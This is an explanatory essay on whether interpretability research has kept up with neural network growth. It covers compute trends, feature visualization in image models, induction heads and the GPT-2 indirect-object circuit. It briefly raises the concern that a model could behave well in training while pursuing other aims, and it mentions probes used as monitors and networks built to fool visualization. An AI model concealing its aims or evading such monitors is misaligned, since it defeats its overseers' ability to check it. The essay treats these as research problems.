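# Whether Interpretability Research Has Kept Pace with the Growth of Neural Networks

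## Scale, interpretability and how to measure a lag

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that nobody sets by hand. Developers choose a design and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the trained network computes. Networks have grown from tens of millions of parameters in 2012 to trillions in 2026, and whether interpretability research has kept up depends a good deal on what one measures.

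### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a language model represents each word as two numbers, and the pair for some word is (1, 2). Real models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has two layers of two neurons each. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs to the first layer are the word's two numbers. Neuron A in that layer has weights 2 and 1 and the constant −1, so it outputs 2×1 + 1×2 − 1 = 3. Neuron B has weights 1 and −1 and no constant, so its sum is 1×1 − 1×2 = −1 and it outputs 0. These outputs are called activations. They vary from word to word, but the weights stay fixed once training ends.

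Each neuron then multiplies its output weights by its activation and adds the result to the pair. Neuron A has output weights 0.5 and −1, so its activation of 3 adds (1.5, −3), and the pair becomes (2.5, −1). Neuron B adds nothing. The second layer starts from (2.5, −1) and adds to it in the same way. This pair is the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each word that might come next.

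Each neuron here has five parameters (two input weights, a constant and two output weights), so four neurons have 20, not counting the tables that turn words into numbers and back. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, have the same basic structure plus attention, a component that copies information from the streams of earlier words into the current one. They are also much wider. In Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, the stream holds 7,168 numbers per token, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running that model faster.

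Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per word, so the toy model needs about 40 operations to process a word. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about 80 more operations. The total is about 120 operations per word, or 120 million for a text of a million words. This is six operations per parameter per token, a rule of thumb that also holds for large transformers that use every parameter on every token.

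### The growth record

Training compute has grown faster than any other measure of size. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models (the largest of their day) has grown five times a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four to six times). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in all. For notable models of every kind since 2010, the dashboard's headline rate is 4.4 times a year, though the regression on the same page gives 4.7. The difference matters little because many of the underlying figures are estimates.

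| Model | Date | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | tens of millions | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | withheld | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | – |

The compute column comes from Epoch AI's list of dated models, which runs to September 2025 and so omits the last two. AlexNet was an image classifier from the University of Toronto, and the three GPT models are OpenAI's language models. The rule of thumb above can be used to check the GPT-3 figure. Dividing the model's compute by six operations for each of its 175 billion parameters implies about 300 billion tokens of training text.

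Since GPT-3, compute has grown much faster than parameter counts. In the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, parameters rose 117-fold and compute about 160-fold. In the six years from GPT-3 to Kimi K3, parameters rose only 16-fold. The largest entry in the list by compute, xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3.

Kimi K3 matters here because it is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and inspect its parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported the company's description of it as the world's largest open-weight system. Open models had previously hovered around 1 trillion parameters, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights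 for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral released a model of that size in October. Not every researcher can run Kimi K3, however. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the files as 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerator chips, which is probably beyond most university groups.

Moonshot AI also concedes that Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed models at the time. The sizes of those two models are not public. OpenAI stopped disclosing sizes with GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and the safety implications of large models, so the table's compute figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate. The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index lists OpenAI,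 Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose parameter counts for several of the most resource-intensive systems.

Developers withhold more than the size of their models. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. The 2025 edition added new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, which may explain part of the fall. Either way, nobody outside the leading companies can calculate how much larger their newest models are than the ones outside researchers study.

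### Growth that parameter counts miss

In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3's router converts the stream's 7,168 numbers into 896 scores, one per expert. After a small correction to each score, the 16 highest-scoring experts run. The model's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion activated parameters out of 2.8 trillion, or under 4%.

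Models also compute more per answer than they used to. A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text before it replies, and each token takes another pass through the network, with no change in the parameter count. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Since then, the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

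These developments make it risky to rank models by any single number. In Epoch AI's list, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 used six times as much training compute as DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a mixture of experts with 236 billion parameters.

### Coarse and fine methods

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. The effort is older than large networks. According to the survey, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that small networks learn neurons with readable meanings, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman used a standard statistical technique to trace how a simple network's internal state changed as it processed a sentence.

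Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They describe two ways to reach this understanding, which correspond roughly to coarse and fine methods.

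A coarse method is to pick one concept in advance and look for a trace of it in the activations. In the toy model, a researcher could collect the pairs for a thousand French words and a thousand English ones. If the second number is usually negative for French and positive for English, a one-line classifier, called a probe, can identify the language from the residual stream. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe detects only a correlation, so the network may carry the information without using it.

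A fine-grained method explains a computation. Sharkey and colleagues call this reverse engineering and divide it into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. For the toy model, one might propose that neuron A marks a word as French by pushing the second number down, and that the second layer then favours French words as the continuation. One could test this by ablating neuron A (switching it off) and checking whether the preference for French disappears.

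Fine-grained methods can also find mechanisms that nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A probe for carried digits, which a person might use to solve such sums, would have missed this mechanism.

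The work a fine-grained method requires grows with the number of parts in the model. The toy model has four neurons. According to *GC-MoE K3*, each of Kimi K3's 896 experts has a hidden width of 3,072, so the experts in a single layer have about 2.75 million neurons in total. A probe needs only one classifier, however large the model is.

### The interpretability gap and five ways to measure it

Barez and colleagues argue that AI capabilities have improved exponentially while methods for explaining internal mechanisms have lagged behind. They call the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it the interpretability gap, and warn that it may widen as models scale. They are concerned about safety because developers mostly shape and check behaviour from outside, through training on human feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour).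 Neither method is reliable against a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. The survey's guiding question is "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?"

Some researchers dispute that the gap is so wide, arguing in 2026 that networks are already largely legible. The definition also has no unit, because capability and understanding have no common scale. Five narrower measures can be used instead.

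Time lag is the time between a system's release and the publication of a study of its internals. A given lag matters more when models are growing faster. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of five times a year, a study published two years after a frontier model's release appears when the newest frontier models are trained with 25 times as much compute, with a range of 16 to 36 times across the confidence interval.

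The size gap is the parameter count of the largest model of known size at publication, divided by that of the model studied. A study of GPT-2 published in August 2026 would have a size gap of about 1,900, since the largest model of known size is Kimi K3. Counting only the parameters that Kimi K3 activates for each token would reduce the gap to about 70. The total count is the better default because an account of the whole model has to include all its experts, but the active count better reflects the work of explaining a single answer. Companies do not disclose the sizes of their largest systems, so the true gap may be larger.

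Coverage is the share of a model's behaviour or components that a method explains. It is the hardest of the five to compare across studies, because researchers choose what to count in the denominator. A method might explain most of a model's neurons but fail to explain most of its answers.

Compute relative to training is the compute a study used divided by the compute used to train the model. The ratio leaves out human labour, which can be the larger expense when people inspect components one at a time.

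Use describes what people did with the result, so it has no formula. It can range from nothing, to a finding that other researchers built on, to a monitor running in a product.

Suppose a company releases a model with 10 billion parameters in January 2023, trained with 10²³ operations. In January 2025 a team publishes a study of it, when the largest model of known size has 1 trillion parameters. The time lag is two years and the size gap is a factor of 100. The model has 500,000 neurons, and the team's descriptions of 100,000 of them pass a test, so coverage is 20% of components. The team tries to explain whole answers to 1,000 prompts and succeeds on 50, so coverage is 5% of behaviour. The study took 10²¹ operations, or 1% of the training compute, and nobody has yet used its results.

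Suppose that in the same month another team publishes a probe for the 1-trillion-parameter model, which came out in December 2024 and took 10²⁵ operations to train. The probe detects requests for help with fraud, and the model's developer runs it on every conversation. The time lag is one month, the size gap is 1, the compute required is a negligible fraction of training, and the probe is in practical use. Coverage is close to zero, because the probe detects only one property and doesn't explain how the model arrives at any answer. If the first team wanted to repeat its more detailed work on this newer model, again using 1% of the training compute, it would need 10²³ operations, as many as it took to train the model it first studied.

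## Feature visualization in image models, from AlexNet to CLIP

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up, but nobody could explain in much detail why it worked so well. Fourteen months after AlexNet's release, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presented a way to see what the inner layers of such a network respond to.

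AlexNet is a convolutional network. Each of its early neurons is a small filter that slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Some layers also pool, keeping only the largest activation in each small block. A filter in the first layer multiplies pixels, so its weights can be viewed as a small picture. A filter in layer 5 multiplies the outputs of layer 4, so a picture of its weights would be meaningless to a viewer.

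### Projecting activations back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus fed a photograph into the network, picked one activation and set every other activation in that layer to zero. They then worked back towards the pixels, undoing each layer in three operations.

The first step is unpooling. If a block holds the activations 0, 5, 2 and 1, pooling keeps only the 5, and the method records its position. Unpooling puts the 5 back in that position and fills the other three with zeros. Rectification then sets negative values to zero, because the original activations were never negative. Finally, the method applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the positions that fed into it. Repeating these steps for every layer below produces an image of whatever in the photograph caused the chosen activation.

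For a random sample of feature maps, the researchers took the nine strongest activations in a validation set of 50,000 images and projected them back into pixels. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses. The photographs that most strongly activated one layer-5 map seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in their backgrounds.

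To check that the projections showed what actually activated a feature map, the researchers slid a grey square across test images. When the square covered the structure that a projection had highlighted, activity in that feature map dropped sharply.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters mostly captured very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and its second layer showed artefacts because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time. The two researchers shrank those filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. Top-5 error on the validation set, the share of images whose correct class was not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.2% to 16.5%.

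However, a projection depends on the photograph, because it uses pooling positions recorded from that one image. It shows what activated a neuron in that image, which may not be what activates the neuron most.

### Searching for the image a neuron prefers

Activation maximisation dispenses with the photograph. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to an ImageNet classifier a month after Zeiler and Fergus, crediting the idea to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. They looked for the image I that solves

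arg max over I of S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the score the network gives to a class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises extreme pixels. To study a hidden neuron, one replaces S with its activation.

The search starts from a blank image. The network processes it, and a backward pass like the one in training calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the score. The method keeps the weights fixed, adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the score minus the penalty, and repeats.

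Before rectification, neuron A from the toy model in the previous section outputs 2x + y − 1 for an input (x, y). With λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the search moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), then to (1.5, 0.75), and converges to (2, 1), which are the neuron's weights. Without the penalty, x and y would grow without limit. The search is useful in a deep network because nobody can read a neuron's preferred input off the weights there.

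Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw class score, not the probability, because a search can raise a probability just by making the other classes less likely. They showed that Zeiler and Fergus's projection is almost the same calculation as the backward pass used in this search. The two differ only at rectification, where the backward pass blocks a signal if the original activation was zero and the projection blocks it if the signal itself is negative.

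The penalty on extreme pixels turned out to be too weak for most hidden neurons. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, showed that a plain search tends to produce an image full of fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly and resembles nothing in a photograph. The article sorted the remedies into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They also suppress genuine edges.
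- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the change can build up.
- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second network considers realistic. The results look the most like photographs, but it can be unclear which details came from the network under study.

A single visualization can mislead even when it is clean. One suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images at once and also optimized them to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had curves running the other way, so the neuron was probably responding to fur. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture, supported this. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and the article concluded that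 neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

### Reading the weights of InceptionV1

The network in that article was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet classification task in 2014, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. It has about 6.8 million parameters, fewer than AlexNet, and around 10,000 neurons. In March 2020 a team at OpenAI began publishing Circuits, a series about InceptionV1 that opened with *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). As set out on Distill, the team planned to work through the neurons one by one, understanding each and its connections.

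The best-studied neurons are ten curve detectors in layer 3b, an early layer. Each responds to curved lines at a particular orientation, and together they cover nearly every orientation. Zeiler and Fergus's figures had hinted at such neurons in 2013, but many researchers doubted that neurons had clear meanings. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues therefore treated the curve family as a test case and described their tests in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

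Feature visualization of neuron 3b:379 reliably produced curves, even when the optimization also rewarded variety. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. His labels matched the activation levels fairly cleanly. Some images that activated the neuron seemed to have no curve until the team traced the activation back to the previous layer and found faint ones. After labeling hundreds of curves, Cammarata was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell whether the faint curves were there.

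The evidence from photographs had a weakness. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activity, weighted by how strongly it fired. The team attributed the rest mainly to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible, but the labels alone can't establish it.

In a cleaner test using drawings, artificial curves at the right angle raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above average, and sharp corners excited them less than smooth arcs. When the team rotated an image, one neuron stopped firing as the next started. The drawings also exposed a flaw, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift an activation by several standard deviations.

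The weights showed how the network builds these neurons. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each simpler curve detector in the layer below to each full curve detector in 3b. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve, so the 3b neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along an arc. Simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they reduce the neuron's activation. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored one rectification step to draw these grids and that many smaller weights remain unexplained.

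To test this account, the team wrote a curve-detecting network by hand, using a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers (Olah, 2020, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, found that these artificial neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of angles and radii. Olah also reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks, part of a different circuit, caused the trained network to misclassify right-facing animals. These results are stronger evidence than a gallery of images because they use the proposed mechanism to predict what the network will do.

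The team initially expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. The earliest prototypes dated from mid-2018, about two and a half years before *Curve Circuits*. *Curve Detectors* argues that this overstates the effort needed to understand a network, because the main function of most neuron families is quickly apparent and the months went into detail and rigour. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. Early vision comprises 1,056 neurons, so this implies around 850 there and only about a quarter of the neurons in the deeper layers. In the same talk, Olah noted that no one yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

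Neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars, which the team called polysemantic, were part of the difficulty. If two such neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections and can't be interpreted on its own. Olah and colleagues attributed these neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads features across shared neurons to save space. This hypothesis later shaped work on language models.

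### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, learned from images paired with text and could classify pictures into categories described in words. Two months later, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in Distill. Using feature visualization and dataset examples, they found neurons in CLIP's later layers that responded to the same idea in several forms. One fired for photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

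The study also found a weakness in CLIP. These neurons respond to writing as well as to objects, so a handwritten label could change the classification. An apple with a note reading "iPod" stuck to it was classified as an iPod. Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill* reported that the researchers expected CLIP to spread quickly into applications, because users could build their own classifiers with plain-language commands, so finding the flaw within two months of release had some practical value. The study did not try to explain the circuits behind these neurons in as much detail as the curve detectors had received.

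### Do larger vision models have clearer neurons?

There was reason to hope that neurons would become easier to understand as models grew. A larger network has more room to give each feature its own neuron, and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether neurons did become easier to understand, using nine image models that ranged in size from GoogLeNet to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million parameters. Some had trained on about a million ImageNet pictures and some on 400 million pictures from the web.

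The test measured whether people could predict a neuron's response. For each of 767 randomly chosen units (filters or other single outputs), a participant saw nine images that excited the unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then picked which of two new photographs would excite it more. In one version the example images were photographs, and in the other they were feature visualizations. Random guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

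With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither model size nor dataset size made a clear difference, and the newest designs scored slightly below GoogLeNet. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every model where the researchers tried both, and scores with them tended to fall as the models' own accuracy rose. The models did differ in where the clear neurons were. In the two CLIP models, trained on the large web dataset, the later layers were easier to interpret than the early ones, which fits the discovery of multimodal neurons near the end of the network.

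The 80% score is weak evidence of understanding because the task was easy. The two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on two models with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores fell steeply when people had studied example photographs, and fell close to chance when they had studied visualizations. People had learned what activated a unit most strongly, but little about its ordinary behaviour.

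The study is good evidence against the idea that scaling alone makes single neurons clearer, at least over a 13-fold range of parameters. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, but its developers hadn't released the weights. The task also can't detect a feature that a network spreads over many neurons, or measure how the network uses a unit. A participant might pass by noticing that a unit responds strongly to blue images without learning anything about its circuit.

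The researchers estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take over 200,000 human answers and cost about $25,000, or around $3.60 a unit. At that price, testing the 2.75 million expert neurons in a single layer of Kimi K3 would cost nearly $10 million, and the task would first have to be adapted to text.

### Visualizations that mislead

Another objection is that feature visualizations may not reflect how a network processes photographs. In 2023 Robert Geirhos and colleagues built networks that behaved normally on photographs but produced arbitrary, unrelated pictures under feature visualization. This is possible because optimised images look different enough from photographs that a few added neurons can tell them apart and send each down a separate path. Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmodified networks process optimised images quite differently from natural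 ones.

One reply is that no one trains a normal network to fool feature visualization. A better reply is that the Circuits researchers never relied on it alone. Olah described visualizations as "variable names" for neurons, meaning memorable labels for things one still has to investigate. *Curve Detectors* had already raised the possibility that a neuron might behave differently away from its extreme activations, and recommended looking at real images. The hand-written network also did not depend on the visualizations being accurate.

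This reply holds for the ten curve neurons but is weaker for much of the rest of InceptionV1, where some neurons got only a few minutes of attention and a visualization was a large part of the evidence.

### Why the programme slowed after 2021

The Circuits series stopped at nine articles in 2021, although its page on Distill still carries the line "Expect more articles on this topic". Distill itself went on hiatus that July. Olah had co-founded Anthropic and turned to language models, which were now the most capable systems. The remaining neurons in InceptionV1 were also harder to explain, since many were polysemantic and the team had no method for separating their meanings. A single family of neurons could take months of labour. For these reasons, a complete account of a seven-year-old classifier was probably a poor use of scarce researchers.

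Some researchers did come back to InceptionV1, one of the most closely studied networks in the field. A decade after its release, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into a larger set of features, to its early layers. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to help represent interpretable features, and Gorton found curve detectors that the 2020 work had missed. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied the later layers, where the grouping of related neurons in one of a layer's parallel branches was "still an enigma". Others retrained InceptionV1 in 2026 to test how readable its neurons could be.

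### The record on the five measures

| Work | Time lag | Size gap | Coverage | Compute relative to training | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus, AlexNet | 14 months | about 1 among image classifiers | sample of feature maps per layer | very small | redesign with lower error |
| Circuits series, InceptionV1 | about 6 years | about 26,000, against GPT-3 | about 30% of neurons | about 5%, by a rough estimate | curve-tracing prototype; ideas for later research |
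| *Multimodal Neurons*, CLIP | 2 months | about 1,000, against GPT-3 | selected neurons | small | exposed a way to fool the model |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine models | 1 to 9 years | about 250, against the largest vision model | 767 units tested | small; main cost was human answers | public dataset |

The 5% figure for InceptionV1 assumes 500 search steps for each of 10,000 neurons, or 5 million passes through the network. Zeiler and Fergus trained a comparable classifier by going through 1.3 million images 70 times, or 91 million passes. Making the pictures took little computation compared with training, but studying them took people a lot of time.

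The size gaps between the image models and GPT-3 partly reflect the field's shift toward language models. Even so, the Circuits team was explaining a 6.8-million-parameter network while its employer, OpenAI, was training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Feature visualization did not have to lag behind new models, since researchers could visualize CLIP's neurons within weeks of its release. They could not trace its circuits nearly as quickly.

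## Circuits in toy transformers and GPT-2

Olah's group at Anthropic turned to language models in 2021 but could not simply repeat the work on InceptionV1. Transformers contain attention heads, which the image classifier lacked, and their neurons proved harder to interpret. The group therefore trained transformers without neurons, starting with the smallest.

### How an attention head moves information

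An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. Each head reads from the residual streams of earlier tokens and writes to the stream of the current one. For every token, it multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to produce three short lists of numbers, called the query, key and value.

To decide how much the current token should draw on an earlier one, the head multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In symbols, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

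Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices.

Suppose an attention head gives the third word of a sentence a score of 2 with the first word, 0 with the second, and a score with itself too low to matter. Softmax turns the scores of 2 and 0 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first word's stream is (1, 2), the second's is (3, 0), and the head copies only the first number of each pair, it adds 0.88×1 + 0.12×3 = 1.24 to the first number in the third word's stream.

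An attention head computes where to read separately from what to copy. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues used this separation to study heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Once the attention weights are fixed, a head only multiplies matrices, so a researcher can multiply them out and read the head's effect as a table of words.

### Transformers without neurons

A transformer with no layers can only predict the next word from the current one, so it learns a table of common pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A transformer with one attention layer also learns triples, in which an earlier word and the current word together affect the prediction of the next. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier words.

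The tables also explained some odd mistakes. A head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also favour "keep … in bay", because it stores the link from "keep" to the current word separately from the link from "keep" to the next word. However, a full table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the one-layer model to understanding a large database. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but nobody could remember all the contents.

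In a two-layer model, attention heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The most important result is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After [A][B] … [A], it predicts [B].

Suppose a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, with each word as one token. In the lower layer, a previous-token head attends from each word to the word before it. At "Dursley", it adds to the stream the information that the preceding word was "Mrs". In the upper layer, the induction head computes its keys from this information, so its query at the second "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley", not the key at the first "Mrs". The head then copies the word it attends to, which raises the score of "Dursley" as the next word.

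A one-layer transformer cannot do this, because its heads compute their keys before any other head has written to the stream. The two-layer mechanism also works for words the model has never seen together. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

The team later found a bug in its code that had hidden some connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attended to the last several tokens, so the two-layer model was more complex than it had looked. A larger limitation was that the model had no neuron layers. These hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and the team had made little progress in interpreting them.

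### Induction heads from toy models to 13 billion parameters

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 500th token and the 50th.

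"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers over the course of training. Every model with at least two layers improved abruptly at in-context learning, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed no abrupt improvement and formed no induction heads.

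The change also caused the kind of errors expected from the mechanism. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, models became better at predicting "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

To test whether the two changes were connected, the team altered the architecture so that a head's key could mix information from a token and the one before it, which let one head do what normally takes two. With this architecture, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The team also ablated individual heads more than 50,000 times and found that almost all in-context learning in small models without neurons came from induction heads.

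The evidence was weaker for larger models, as the researchers' own grading shows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, no neurons | Small, with neurons | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 training snapshots of each full-scale model, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and they ran no ablations on these models. They acknowledged that models might learn to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and matched words across English, French and German. This shows that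 induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of in-context learning depends on them.

Causal evidence for larger models came later. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all the induction heads in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced accuracy to chance on an in-context task made of artificial token sequences. The same ablation made a 3-billion-parameter model much less accurate, though still better than chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. Because the sequences were artificial, the result does not show how models learn from ordinary text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simplified model, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context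 length.

### Activation patching

Researchers who start from a behaviour rather than a head can use activation patching to find the parts of the network responsible. This method moves activations from one run of the model into another. For example, the sentence "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" should continue with "Mary".

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
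2. Run it on a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names, such as "Anna and Paul went to the store, Lisa gave a mango to", and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again, replacing one head's output with the saved one, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure the logit difference again. If it falls, the head carried information that the model was using to choose "Mary".
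5. Repeat for every head and average over many sentences.

Plain patching does not show whether a head affects the answer directly or through other heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a refinement called path patching, which holds the other heads at their original outputs so that the replacement can affect the answer only through the chosen route. The researchers could start at the final prediction, find the heads that affected it directly, then the heads that influenced those, and so on back to the input.

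### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied this method to GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. Earlier work on language models had mostly located individual components. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a university course page, dates the study of whole circuits to 2022.

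The model gave "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The test is lenient because it compares only two names. The same model scored lower, at 79.7%, in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), probably because that study required the correct name to be the top prediction.

The circuit finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one left over. Wang and colleagues traced it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

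| Class of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | record at each token which token came before |
| Induction | 4 | signal that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer later heads away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
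| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | copy names mainly when the name movers are missing |

The researchers replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with those from sentences where the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred "John". Other swaps separated the two signals the heads carry, one for the repeated name and one for its position. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

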